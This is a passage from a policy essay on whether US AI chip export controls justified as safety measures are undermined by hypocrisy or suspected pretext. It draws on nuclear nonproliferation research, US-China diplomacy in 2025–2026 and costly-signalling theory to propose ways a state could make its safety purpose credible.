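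A can also act without blaming anyone. If it simply stops selling chips, it has made no demand that B could deflect by questioning A's standing. In *Waving the Banner of Democracy*, Nili asks a related question about sanctions: why should a country's own serious racial injustices weaken its reasons to limit its ties with a racist regime? Staying silent about the foreign victims would not help the domestic ones. Nili thinks hypocrisy can still count against a policy, though not always decisively, and he explains this by looking at motives. Motives also seem to be the right thing to examine in the case of chips, because a government that exempts its own equally dangerous laboratories gives others a reason to doubt that it is acting because of the danger.

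People who are complicit in a wrong may also lack the standing to condemn it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, and G. A. Cohen's list of replies to them includes "you gave me the means to do it". Canada, which had supplied India with a reactor, could expect a similar reply after India's 1974 nuclear test. So could a government whose companies had equipped B's laboratories for years.

Concentrating on hypocrisy is dangerous because a state can become consistent by behaving worse. During the 2016 campaign, Donald Trump said he was not sure that a nuclear-armed Japan would be a bad thing for the United States. A president who welcomed every country's nuclear weapons would have no double standard, but the world would be more dangerous. *Limitations of hypocrisy as a strategy of critique in international politics* makes a similar point, that the charge tends to direct attention to whether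 a powerful state is consistent and away from the principle at stake.

### Does the weapon states' conduct affect anyone else's?

Hypocrisy might make other countries less willing to uphold a rule, even if the rule is still justified. Commentators had long disagreed about whether disarmament and nonproliferation are linked, with each side treating its answer as obvious. So Jeffrey Knopf (2012), in *Nuclear Disarmament and Nonproliferation*, collected all the arguments he could find for and against a link. He grouped them under security, institutions, norms, domestic politics and psychology, and asked what evidence would bear on each.

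His summary of the results, the Belfer Center's *Bolstering Nonproliferation through Disarmament Progress*, separates direct from indirect links. A link is direct if the armed states' behaviour leads another country to seek the bomb, as when Indian leaders cite China's arsenal. It is indirect if their behaviour leads countries that would never build a bomb to lose interest in stopping those that might. Brazil, for instance, said in 2008 that it would accept no additions to the treaty's restrictions until the armed states made more progress on disarmament. Brazil was also protecting its enrichment technology and planning a nuclear submarine, so its appeal to disarmament may have been partly a pretext.

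Knopf concludes that visible commitment to disarmament probably strengthens support for nonproliferation, but only modestly. He thinks the best reason to expect this is fairness. Countries resent taking on new duties while others neglect old ones, and may withhold help even when they would be worse off if the rules failed. Economists have found the same behaviour in the ultimatum game, which *Justice and the Nonproliferation Regime* (2019) applies to the treaty. One player proposes how to split some money, and if the other rejects the split, neither gets anything. A purely selfish player would accept any amount, but real players often turn down small shares. Governments may, however, accept unfair terms that students in a laboratory would reject.

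*US nuclear weapons and non-proliferation* (Kroenig, 2016) provides the main evidence against a link. Using data from 1945 to 2011, it found no relationship between the size of the American arsenal and whether other countries explored, sought or acquired nuclear weapons, their exports of sensitive nuclear technology, or voting on proliferation in the UN Security Council. This is strong evidence against the simple idea that cutting warheads persuades other countries to forgo nuclear weapons. It is weaker evidence against Knopf's claim that countries without nuclear weapons pay more attention to signs that the five nuclear-weapon states mean to keep theirs indefinitely than to the number of warheads. If a country retired thousands of old bombs while ordering a new generation, Kroenig's measure would record only the cut.

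The years after President Obama endorsed a world without nuclear weapons are a better test of Knopf's view, and the results are discouraging. New Paradigms Forum's *The Incoherence of "Disarmament versus Nonproliferation"* argues that a warmer atmosphere at treaty meetings did not change other governments' policies. Disarmament could even backfire, because some of the 31 countries that the Arms Control Association counts under the American nuclear umbrella might want their own bombs if they stopped trusting it. Knopf takes this seriously but finds that allies judge American promises more by the quality of the relationship than by the size of the arsenal.

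Members of the treaty meet about every five years to review it. The 2026 conference, held in New York from 27 April to 22 May, was the third in a row to end without an agreed document. According to Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), the American delegation insisted on wording that faulted Iran. Iran refused, and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on Iranian nuclear facilities that were under international safeguards. Russia blocked agreement in 2022 over a Ukrainian nuclear plant it occupied, and the United States did so in 2015 over a proposed conference on the Middle East.

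The countries that blocked agreement in these three years were mostly nuclear-armed, and they did so over particular conflicts, so this record does not prove that double standards have ruined the regime. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) does put part of the blame on the five powers' reluctance to discuss disarmament seriously. But Elbahtimy (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*, reports that the members came remarkably close to agreement in 2026, even though the final draft had watered down much of the language on the armed states' obligations (Inter Press Service, 2026). Resentment evidently did not stop most unarmed countries from negotiating, though it may still affect what they do between conferences. Kimball (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, finds strong support for the treaty in speeches but weak follow-through.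 Knopf's indirect link would predict roughly this, but the pattern could have many other causes.

### Would the charge stick to AI controls?

The charge of a double standard is stronger for AI than for nuclear weapons, because the United States has a much weaker claim to other countries' consent than the five recognized nuclear-weapon states do. No treaty on AI sorts countries into those that may build dangerous models and those that may not. China never agreed to the chip controls, and the diffusion rule would have capped computing power in most of the world without the consent of the countries affected.

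Washington has made no promise on AI like Article VI, so it has not broken its word, and there is less cause for the resentment Knopf describes among people who kept their half of a bargain. New Paradigms Forum's *Haves and Have-Nots* observes that disputes over nuclear weapons have been framed in moral terms more often than disputes over other technologies. Part of the reason may be that the treaty supplies a standard to appeal to. But a state that promises nothing also gives nothing in return. Washington would also do badly on Nye's conditions, because "global AI dominance" goes well beyond self-defence, and offering countries more chips if they copy American export policy puts some pressure on their independence.

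B also has no agreed right to peaceful use that A could violate, but it can complain that A takes more from it than a nuclear exporter would. Power stations usually run on uranium enriched to about 5 percent and bombs need about 90, so inspectors can measure enrichment to tell the two uses apart. The same chip can train a virus model or read hospital scans, so withholding it blocks both uses. Commercial interests strengthen B's complaint, because A's companies may pick up every customer that B's companies lose, whereas the five do not sell warheads and gain no customers when another country renounces them.

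Chip controls restrict China less than the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty restricts its members without nuclear weapons. Those members must never build a bomb, even with their own uranium and engineers. China may design its own chips and train whatever models it can, and the United States only declines to help. The controls are therefore closer to the Nuclear Suppliers Group than to the treaty, and a state needs less standing to refuse a sale than to judge who may have a technology. That defense fails when Washington tells a company in the Netherlands or Malaysia whom it may serve, because the United States is then making a demand rather than withholding its own help.

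Singh's best argument also applies poorly to pandemic risk. India could say that its own bomb would deter China's. But if A has a model that could help an amateur make a virus, B gains no protection by building a second one, and there are then two models that someone might steal. Singh's question is still just as hard to answer for military AI: if such systems keep A safe, why shouldn't B have them?

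Nuclear-armed states have one excuse that A lacks. Kennedy could not have scrapped America's missiles in 1963 without trusting the Soviet Union to scrap its own. But a government that believes a model could help an amateur start a pandemic can forbid its own companies to release it, whatever B does, without weakening its army.

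## Whether suspected pretext makes rivals less willing to cooperate

State A can forbid its own companies to release a dangerous model, but only B's government can close a laboratory in B, and that government may have stopped listening to A's warnings when A banned chip exports to B. Qian made a version of this objection when she wrote that calling export controls "AI safety" harms the cause of AI safety in China. Even a fully justified ban can make B less willing to give help that A needs.

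Spelled out, the objection is a chain of events:

1. B's officials read the ban as an attempt to hold their country back.
2. They therefore give less weight to the safety warning that came with it.
3. They refuse talks, inspections or precautions that they would otherwise have accepted.
4. They build their own supply of chips, and A loses the power to restrict them.

The last step can happen without the others. A country that loses its supplier will look for another, whether or not it thinks the supplier was lying. If suspicion of A's motives does damage of its own, it should show up mainly in what B believes and what it refuses.

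Suppose A warns that a new kind of model could teach amateurs to make a virus, and proposes that both countries test such models before release. Testing would cost B $10 billion and save it $30 billion if the danger is real, which B initially thinks is 20 percent likely. If B trusts A, the warning raises its estimate to about 69 percent, as it did for the ally in the earlier calculation. The expected savings are then about $21 billion, so B agrees. If B thinks A only wants the market, its estimate stays at 20 percent, the expected savings are $6 billion, and B refuses.

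But B might believe the safety case and still refuse. If testing would also delay B's companies and lose them $15 billion in sales, the total cost would be $25 billion, more than the $21 billion benefit. An outsider would see the same refusal whether B doubted the safety case or believed it, and most of the evidence about China has this problem.

### Why rivals expect the worst

The political scientist John Herz named the security dilemma in 1950. When a state arms or otherwise protects itself, its rivals feel less safe and respond, and it may end up no safer than before. This can happen even if no state wants a conflict. Robert Jervis argued in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that the problem is worst when attack is easier than defence and when states can't tell defensive measures from offensive ones. Chip controls are hard to tell apart in this way because a ban meant to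 buy time for safety work can withhold exactly the same chips as one meant to secure military dominance.

This theory predicts that B will protect itself even against an honest A, because B can't verify A's honesty and A's next government may be different. It therefore isn't strictly about pretext. If it is right, a purer motive would gain A very little unless B could see it.

Psychologists add that people tend to explain a rival's hostile acts by its character and its friendly acts by its circumstances. The political scientist Ole Holsti found this pattern in John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state for most of the 1950s, who attributed conciliatory Soviet moves to weakness. On that view, almost nothing the Soviet Union did could have improved his opinion of it. Something similar happened in 1999, when American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three journalists.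 The United States said it had hit the wrong building, but many people in China have never believed it.

Reactive devaluation is the related habit of valuing a proposal less because an adversary made it. In an early experiment, Constance Stillinger, Lee Ross and colleagues asked American pedestrians about a plan for both superpowers to deeply cut their nuclear arsenals. When told that President Reagan had proposed it, 90 percent thought it was even-handed or good for the United States. The figure was 80 percent when they were told it came from unnamed policy analysts, and 44 percent when they were told it came from the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. Ifat Maoz and colleagues later found the same effect among Israeli Jews, who rated a plan by their own government lower when they thought Palestinians had written it.

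These results don't prove that people were irrational. Gorbachev presumably wouldn't have proposed a plan that hurt his own country, so his name was some evidence about who would benefit. B's officials could reason the same way about a testing scheme designed in A.

### Paying to punish a motive

Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003), in *On the Nature of Fair Behavior*, came closer to isolating motive. They used an ultimatum game, in which both players get nothing if the responder rejects the proposed split. The proposer could choose between only two splits, one of which was always eight units for the proposer and two for the responder.

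| What the proposer could have offered instead | Share of players who rejected the 8–2 split |
|---|---|
| An equal split (5–5) | 44 percent |
| Only the same split (8–2) | 18 percent |
| Everything for the proposer (10–0) | 9 percent |

Players who rejected the split gave up the same two units each time, so the differences in rejection rates must come from what the choice revealed about the proposer. A government that chooses a broad ban when a narrow one would be at least as safe looks like the proposer who could have split the money equally. When the proposer had no alternative, 18 percent of players still rejected the unequal offer, which suggests that some resentment of unequal rules would remain even if everyone accepted that the motive was good.

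In *Perspective-Taking and the Security Dilemma* (2024), Joshua Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek report parallel survey experiments in China and the United States. In both countries, people failed to see how threatening their own side's defensive moves look to the other, as the security dilemma predicts. Imagining the other side's point of view, which diplomats often recommend as a cure, could backfire in these experiments, because thinking about what a rival wants can make the rival seem more threatening.

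Other surveys in the two countries suggest that people may retaliate without considering the other side's motive. In *Reciprocity and Public Opposition to Foreign Direct Investment*, Chilton, Milner and Tingley found that Chinese and American respondents were more opposed to a foreign takeover when the buyer's country restricted takeovers by their own companies. B's public might want to answer A's ban with another restriction simply because A imposed one first.

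None of these experiments tested a warning about dangerous AI, and their participants had no intelligence agencies or scientific advisers to consult. The results make it plausible that suspicion reduces cooperation, but they can't show how much it has affected decisions in Beijing.

### What the Chinese government says about the controls

The Chinese government has called the chip controls a pretext from the start. In October 2022 a foreign ministry spokeswoman, Mao Ning, said the United States was abusing export controls to preserve its technological "hegemony". The commerce ministry made much the same complaint on 17 November 2026, the day after Washington restricted remote access to advanced chips. CNA's *China slams new US chip curbs, vows 'necessary measures'* (2026) explains that the new rule requires data centres anywhere in the world to have an American licence to supply large amounts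 of computing power from such chips to companies based in China. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that the ministry accused Washington of stretching the concept of national security and departing from what the two presidents had agreed. The ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted, but also asked for consultation.

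These statements are weak evidence of what Chinese officials believe. Beijing would gain from persuading other countries that the controls are a trade weapon, even if its own experts thought the safety case was sound. It made the accusation in 2022, when American officials mostly spoke of military advantage and human rights, and repeated it in 2026, when AI-directed cyberattacks had become a real problem. Because Beijing makes the accusation about every control, whatever its terms, the accusation is little help in judging any particular one.

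China's own proposals show what it asks for, so they are more informative than its replies to journalists. Xi Jinping announced a Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023, one day after the Biden administration tightened its chip rules. The initiative calls for testing AI systems according to their level of risk, and it also objects to technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures". In July 2025, three days after the White House published its *AI Action Plan*, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation and warned that the technology could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies.

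So the controls did not stop China from discussing AI safety, but these proposals tie safety to access to technology. A government would write such proposals whether it resented the controls or was simply behind and wanted chips.

### Talks that went ahead

China has mostly attended talks about AI risk despite the controls, which suggests that they have not made it unwilling to cooperate. In November 2023, about two weeks after the United States tightened its chip rules, both countries signed the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of advanced AI, along with more than two dozen others. In May 2024, American and Chinese officials met in Geneva for their governments' first dedicated talks on AI, and the Chinese delegation used them to complain about American restrictions.

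Beijing does break off security talks in protest. In July 2024 it suspended discussions with Washington on arms control and nonproliferation, citing American arms sales to Taiwan, not chips. Four months later, with the chip controls still in force, Xi and President Biden agreed that humans must keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. This suggests that Beijing treated Taiwan, but not the chip controls, as a reason to stop talking. However, the Geneva talks had no second round under Biden, and the nuclear statement required neither country to give up anything it obviously wanted.

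Something similar happened in 2026. On 8 September, three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models by training on their answers, a practice known as distillation. China called the accusation groundless. Twelve days later, the two governments still set up an AI dialogue, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026). After Xi's visit to Washington that week, both sides announced a channel for handling AI incidents and scheduled further talks for November (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026).

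The remote access rule was then a fairly sharp test, because the Commerce Department issued it three days before Xi and Trump were due to meet in Shenzhen. The meeting went ahead, and Xi called there for closer coordination against AI's security risks (Xiong (2026), *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*). Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said the presidents had also agreed that humans should be involved in any major military action that uses AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

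In September, Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Xi urged safeguards. In one respect, this is the reverse of what the objection predicts, which is that the restricted country will turn down safety measures. Xi's support proves little about his sincerity, since a country that is behind has an obvious interest in slowing the leader down. Still, a government that wants to keep its lead can obstruct cooperation directly, whether or not its rival suspects its motives.

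All this cooperation required little of either government. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University quoted by Lim and Kok, pointed out that an alert system doesn't require the two countries to trust each other, only to recognise that both are vulnerable. Manoj Harjani of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore doubted that it would do much to reduce competition. The two governments have struggled to use such channels before, as when American officials couldn't reach their Chinese counterparts after the Belgrade bombing.

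Suspicion would matter much more for laboratory inspections, which could expose a country's secrets as well as the dangers of its AI. Chinese officials have some reason to worry about this even in ordinary talks. According to Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, former American officials have recommended the AI dialogue because it gives Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. China's attendance at talks therefore doesn't show that it would let inspectors in, and the two countries haven't yet tested whether it would.

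### When China held back from buying

The case that best fits the objection is the sale of Nvidia's H20 chip to China. In July 2025, just after the Trump administration had agreed to let Nvidia sell the chip there again, Howard Lutnick said on television that the aim was to sell China enough to get its developers "addicted" to American technology. The *Financial Times* reported the next month that some Chinese leaders had found his remarks insulting, and that regulators had then discouraged companies from buying the chip.

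China's access to chips had just improved, so a new shortage can't explain the reaction. But Chinese regulators had also summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws in the H20, and the government already wanted its companies to buy from Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei. Lutnick may have given officials a reason to do something they already favoured.

Much the same happened with the more powerful H200. In January 2026, after Washington had approved sales, Reuters reported that Chinese customs officials were blocking the chip and that the government had told companies to buy it only when necessary. Beijing reportedly approved a first batch later that month. Nvidia later sold China chips from the H200 family, but in November Bessent still described a "paucity of orders", which he attributed to China's efforts to build its own chips.

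A government may turn down chips it needs because it thinks the seller wants to make it dependent, or because demand for foreign chips takes customers away from its own factories. Beijing could refuse for the second reason while believing everything Washington says about safety. In either case, refusing chips doesn't show that China has become less willing to prevent a pandemic.

### Plans that were older than the controls

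China was trying to make its own chips long before the October 2022 export controls, so its early policies can't have been a reaction to them. It set up a national investment fund for the chip industry in 2014, and the following year, in its *Made in China 2025* plan, it set a target of 70 percent self-sufficiency in core components and materials. In 2017 it adopted a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030.

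The controls may well have sped up China's efforts to build its own chip supply chain. Sun describes how one development zone in Beijing refunds 40 percent of a company's computing costs if it uses Chinese AI chips but 30 percent if it uses foreign ones. When foreign chips become scarce, Chinese chips become more attractive even if the subsidy stays the same. Sun also quotes Kyle Chan's congressional testimony that the controls had prompted an accelerated national effort to build a complete chip supply chain. But companies respond to prices and shortages, so the controls would have this drawback even if no Chinese executive suspected that they were a pretext.

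China also had its own reasons for worrying about AI. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* traces the views of three prominent researchers. One of them, Huang Tiejun of Peking University, wrote about machines surpassing the human brain in 2015 and co-wrote a paper on the risks of artificial general intelligence in 2021. Most of the statements Logogram cites were in Chinese and aimed at Chinese audiences, so the speakers probably weren't mainly trying to impress foreigners. But some had other motives. Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University is also chief scientist of a company that sells AI security products.

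The Chinese government's rules also serve domestic purposes. By the end of 2025 it had registered 748 generative AI services, according to Sun, and applicants had to test for 31 kinds of risk. Many of these involve political content that the Communist Party wants to suppress, which would concern the government whatever the United States did. If China takes such precautions for its own reasons, suspicion of A's motives can't weaken them much. It can do more to weaken precautions that require the two countries to share secrets or rely on each other's word.

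### Allies after the June cutoff

Allied countries are a useful comparison because they have much less reason than China to think that American controls are meant to weaken them. In June 2026 the order against Anthropic's models cut off allied businesses and government agencies without warning. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), of the University of Surrey, responded in *Sovereign by necessity?* that access to the best models had become a privilege the producing country could withdraw in days, "without regard to alliances".

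They think most countries can't afford to train leading models of their own, so they recommend combining cheaper protections: negotiating guarantees of access, running models on computers in their own country, pooling resources with neighbours and keeping models with downloadable weights in reserve. Chinese companies now lead in downloadable models, so an American order meant to keep a dangerous capability from foreigners could push allies towards Chinese suppliers. The reserve models would also be weaker than the leading American ones. In a joint British and American test, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, reached step 17 on average in a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, while the leading American models reached step 28.5.

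This advice hardly depends on Washington's motives. Woodward and Rogoyski say that the order was "ostensibly" about cybersecurity, which suggests some doubt about its purpose. But a hospital that lost access on 12 June would want a backup even if it fully trusted the officials' motives, because the order damaged confidence that access is reliable, whatever it did to confidence in Washington's sincerity.

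The Kimi K3 test is some evidence that safety cooperation survived. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published it together on 23 July, about three weeks after the order was lifted. So Britain could have good reason to rely less on American models and still keep working with American safety officials. China seems to be doing something similar, though on less friendly terms.

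### Telling distrust from competition

The record is consistent with suspicion having a modest effect on cooperation, like the one Knopf found for nuclear disarmament, or no effect at all. China kept talking, complaining and building chips, but a government that trusted Washington completely and wanted to catch up could have done the same. The talks also don't show that suspicion is harmless, since nobody knows what China would have agreed to without the controls.

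The earlier testing proposal suggests how to tell whether B refused out of distrust or in order to compete. Some changes to the proposal would alter B's answer only if distrust was the reason, and others only if competition was.

| What changes | B refused because it distrusted A | B refused in order to compete |
|---|---|---|
| A neutral country confirms the danger with evidence B can check | B agrees | B still refuses |
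| A compensates B's companies for the delay | B still refuses | B agrees |
| A leak shows that A's officials cared only about sales, but the ban stays the same | B becomes harder to persuade of any danger | B's answer stays the same |

Lutnick's interview was the closest parallel to the leak, but it affected purchases rather than safety measures. It was only one event, and Beijing had other reasons to act as it did. A government can be both distrustful and competitive, in which case B might refuse to cooperate until A had dealt with both problems.

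The new incident channel could provide better evidence. Suppose Washington used it to warn Beijing that an AI system was attacking Chinese power stations, and gave enough detail for Chinese engineers to block the attack. Acting on the warning would not put China's AI companies at a disadvantage. If Beijing ignored it but acted promptly on a similar warning from Singapore, distrust would explain the difference much better than competition would.

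## How a self-interested state can make its safety purpose credible

A government that fears a pandemic and one that only wants B's customers can issue the same warning, and both will say their motives are good. To be believed, A has to do something that a government that only wanted customers would avoid. Political scientists call such an act a costly signal. It reveals an actor's aims because an actor with other aims would lose too much by doing it.

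### What a signal has to cost

Suppose that A's allies will join its chip ban only if they believe A is worried about a pandemic. Their help would be worth $12 billion to a sincere government, because it would reduce the risk further. Their help would be worth $5 billion to an insincere one, because B's companies would have nowhere else to buy chips and would lose more customers. A could try to convince the allies with one of three measures.

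| Cost of the measure | Sincere government | Insincere government | What the allies learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 billion | Takes it | Takes it | Nothing |
| $8 billion | Takes it | Refuses | Whether A is sincere |
| $14 billion | Refuses | Refuses | Nothing |

A measure that costs both governments the same distinguishes them only if it costs between $5 billion and $12 billion. Taking the $8 billion measure would show that A values safety, but A could be sincere and still want B's customers.

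This stops working when lying is very profitable. If the allies' trust were worth $15 billion to an insincere government, any cost high enough to deter it would also deter a sincere one. A would then need a measure that costs an insincere government much more than a sincere one, such as a binding commitment to lift the ban once inspectors confirm that B's laboratories have closed. That commitment would deprive an insincere government of the market it was lying to get, but a sincere government would lose almost nothing. *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder, 2026) makes the general point that a signal must be costly to a dishonest sender but not necessarily to an honest one.

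Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, sorts signals by when a state pays and whether its later conduct affects the bill. Most of the examples here come from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University that has applied the scheme to AI:

- **Sunk costs:** the state pays now, whatever happens later, as when it builds facilities for testing AI.
- **Instalment costs:** it pays later, whatever happens, as when it keeps accounting for the chips in its data centres.
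- **Tied hands:** it pays later, but only if it breaks its word, as when it publicly promises to test its models.
- **Reducible costs:** it pays now and recovers some of the money by keeping its word, as with a deposit.

In Quek's experiments, all four types of cost made a signal more believable when they were high, but only reducible costs did so when they were low.

### Promising not to use overwhelming power

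In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) apply this theory to a more dangerous case than a chip ban, in which the United States might acquire AI powerful enough to threaten its rivals' survival as sovereign states, and a rival might start a war to prevent this. They ask how Washington could show in advance that it wouldn't use such power. The options they consider range from speeches to weapons that can't be used to strike first, and a rival would find most of them hard to verify.

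| Measure | What a rival could check | What would stay uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Diplomatic assurances | What officials say | Whether they mean it |
| Appointing officials with a record of restraint | Their public careers | How they would behave with far more power |
| Writing respect for sovereignty into the documents that set out how AI models should behave | The published text | Whether every model obeys it, including secret ones |
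| Giving Congress more control over war and covert action | The law | How a president would use any exceptions for secrecy |
| Keeping valuable chips in a country that could seize them | The chips | Whether the United States would take them back by force |
| Building weapons that fire only in response to an attack | The weapons, with intrusive inspection | Whether unrestricted weapons exist elsewhere |
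| Automatic penalties for a first strike | The mechanism, with enough access | Whether someone could fool the trigger |

Patell and Guest think sunk and instalment costs would fail here, because an aggressive state has even more to gain from a rival's trust than a restrained one. Penalties have a different weakness. A sum that looks enormous today might be trivial to a country that AI had made vastly richer. An aggressive president could also succeed a restrained one. Under their model, a rival holds back from war only if

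probability that the government turns aggressive ≤ cost of a preventive war ÷ cost of domination

If domination would be five times as bad for the rival as the war, the rival will tolerate up to a 20 percent chance of being dominated. The state may therefore not need to reassure its rival completely, especially if the rival also doubts that such overwhelming power is possible.

In the model, both kinds of state will also make a promise and keep it if the penalty for breaking it is at least as large as everything an aggressive state could gain. The rival can then rely on the promise without knowing which kind of state it faces. A penalty that large may be impossible when the prize is global dominance, but the prize in a chip ban is mostly market share, so a large deposit might be enough.

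### Seven measures for a chip ban

If A forbids its own laboratories to build the model it won't let B build, it gives up some of its lead. A government that fears the model will accept that loss much more readily than one that wants the lead, so this is probably the most informative of the measures. A could fake this restraint by setting the domestic limit just above anything its companies plan to build, or by never enforcing it.

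The American debate shows another problem, which is that a call for restraint can look self-serving when it comes from the leader. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called in September for AI developers to improve their models more slowly. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) pointed out that Amodei's company, Anthropic, was winning the race at the time. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) had already predicted accusations that Anthropic wanted strict rules to lock in its dominance. A slowdown may suit whichever American company is ahead. But the United States would still lose some of its lead over China, so a compulsory slowdown would be better evidence of Washington's motives than of Anthropic's. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes principles for legislation and lists voluntary steps by Anthropic. Legislation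 would be the better signal, since a company can quietly drop a voluntary step.

If A publishes its evidence of danger, B can judge the danger without trusting A. The best evidence is something other scientists can repeat, such as a test of how much a model helps amateurs grow a harmless virus. Intelligence reports are less convincing, because A can release the frightening ones and withhold the rest. Publication can also expose a spy or teach someone to do what A fears, so A's silence doesn't prove it has no evidence.

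A capability threshold would make clear which danger A fears. If the ban applied only to the computing power needed for models above a stated level of skill in virology, anyone could see when it covered too much. A would lose some discretion, and a laboratory in B might develop models just below the threshold. A could fake this measure by choosing a threshold that protects its own companies, or by moving it whenever B's companies came close.

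The American rule of November 2026 on remote access sets a precise threshold for computing power. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives it as 12 million units of total processing performance supplied to companies based in China or certain other countries. That equals 2,500 chips rated at 4,800 units each, the threshold in the GAIN AI Act. The limit is the same for a Chinese company that reads hospital scans as for one that trains a virus model. Daley's *Proving the Negative* (2026) defends computing power as a warning sign for now, because large training runs need visible data centres. But he notes that some models gain new abilities by computing for longer when they answer, without another training run.

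An expiry date makes A explain again why it needs the ban. A sincere government loses little by this, apart from the risk that B will wait for the ban to end. An insincere government could renew the ban as a formality, so the ban should lapse unless A publishes a fresh finding of danger. How A chose the date also matters. CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* describes a truce in late 2025 in which Washington suspended a rule on the subsidiaries of listed Chinese companies for a year, while Beijing suspended parts of its own export controls. The one-year term came from bargaining, so it was not evidence of how long any danger would last.

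Outside reviewers could tell allies whether secret evidence supports the ban without showing it to them. For disputes over monitoring AI, Daley suggests a panel with security clearances, or one that both sides trust. The panel would keep its methods secret but publish its conclusions and how uncertain they are. Review would delay A's restrictions, and reviewers would sometimes decide against A. A could also fake a review by appointing friends or ignoring the advice. The November rule took effect on the day the government published it, with public comments open until 19 January 2027. A government has a decent reason to act before hearing comments, because advance notice lets buyers stockpile, but an agency that reads comments on its own rule isn't an outside reviewer.

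A sincere government loses almost nothing by refusing revenue from exemptions, since it wouldn't exempt a dangerous buyer at any price. An insincere one may not lose much either, because such fees are small beside a national budget and a government can take payment in other forms, such as trade concessions. CSIS argues that bargaining with controls has given allies reason to question the purpose of any control Washington asks them to share. A would therefore have to keep its controls out of trade talks as well. If it needed a fee to discourage risky purchases, it could give the money to an international vaccine fund.

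Offering to rent supervised computing power to B's harmless companies, already discussed as a test of why A wants its lead, would also suggest that A doesn't want those companies to fail, though A would have to monitor them and might lose part of its lead. The obvious way to fake the offer is to set terms nobody would accept, such as a right to read hospital records or cut off service without notice. Keeping the rental chips in a neutral country could help. That country would check how B's companies used them and keep serving harmless users if A tried to withdraw for commercial reasons.

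### Which of the four views would be satisfied?

| Measure | Intentionalism | Only the justification counts | Safety as a condition | The lead as the safety measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same limits at home | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Published evidence | No | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Capability threshold | No | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Expiry date | No | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Outside review | No | Yes | Partly | Partly |
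| No revenue from exemptions | Partly | No | Partly | Partly |
| Safe access | Yes | Yes | Partly | Only if the lead survives |

Intentionalists want to know whether A is aiming at a wrongful loss. Safe access is the best evidence that it isn't, because it lets hospitals and other harmless users keep their computing power. Anti-intentionalists don't need evidence of A's motives, but they would still welcome most of these measures, which make the rule fairer or its justification easier to check. They would care about fees only if fees distorted who got an exemption.

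On the condition view, a ban that really expires when the danger ends depends on that danger, even if every official who signed it cared only about the market. For defenders of the lead, domestic limits matter most, because they are how a country uses its lead to work on safety. On their view, the expiry date should match the time the safety work needs.

### When openness helps an enemy

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that inspections which reassure a rival can also show the rival where the inspected state is weak. After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never reassured other governments that Iraq had ended its weapons programmes, and their remaining doubts contributed to the war of 2003.

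State A could face the same problem. Inspectors who checked its domestic limits might learn how its best laboratory trains models, or how quickly its army could get computing power. Daley adds that better AI increases this risk, because analysts can extract more information from the same records, including old ones.

If disclosure added $5 billion in security risks to the $8 billion measure, the total cost would be $13 billion, and even the sincere government would refuse. Allies therefore shouldn't infer much about A's sincerity from its refusal of such a costly disclosure. Refusing a low-cost measure would be stronger evidence that A is insincere. An expiry date, for example, reveals no military secrets, so security is a poor reason to refuse one.

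For riskier disclosures, Daley proposes monitoring that would show inspectors whether a training run had exceeded the agreed limit without revealing anything else about it. A could check what information the inspectors kept. Nobody yet knows whether this would work against a determined state. Governments can also start by limiting what is already visible. The most successful arms agreement between the world wars limited large warships, which spies could monitor without inspections. Large data centres may be similarly easy to spot, although it is much harder to see what their chips are doing.

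### When a rival takes the concession and gives nothing back

B might rent the chips, use A's ten-month pause to catch up and offer nothing in return. Even friendly behaviour from B would prove little about its intentions because, as Yoder points out, a rising state with hostile aims has good reason to cooperate while others are still strong enough to hold it back.

Patell and Guest answer a similar complaint by saying that restraint benefits the state that shows it, since it makes a war less likely. Most of the seven measures also help A whatever B does. Published evidence may bring allies into the ban, and domestic limits reduce the risk that A's own laboratories will cause the pandemic. Refusing exemption fees doesn't give B anything it could use against A.

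The objection is much stronger against safe access and a pause, but A can at least make access reversible. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran had a "snapback" mechanism, under which a complaint of serious violations would bring back United Nations sanctions unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Similarly, a rental contract could end automatically if monitors found a dangerous training run.

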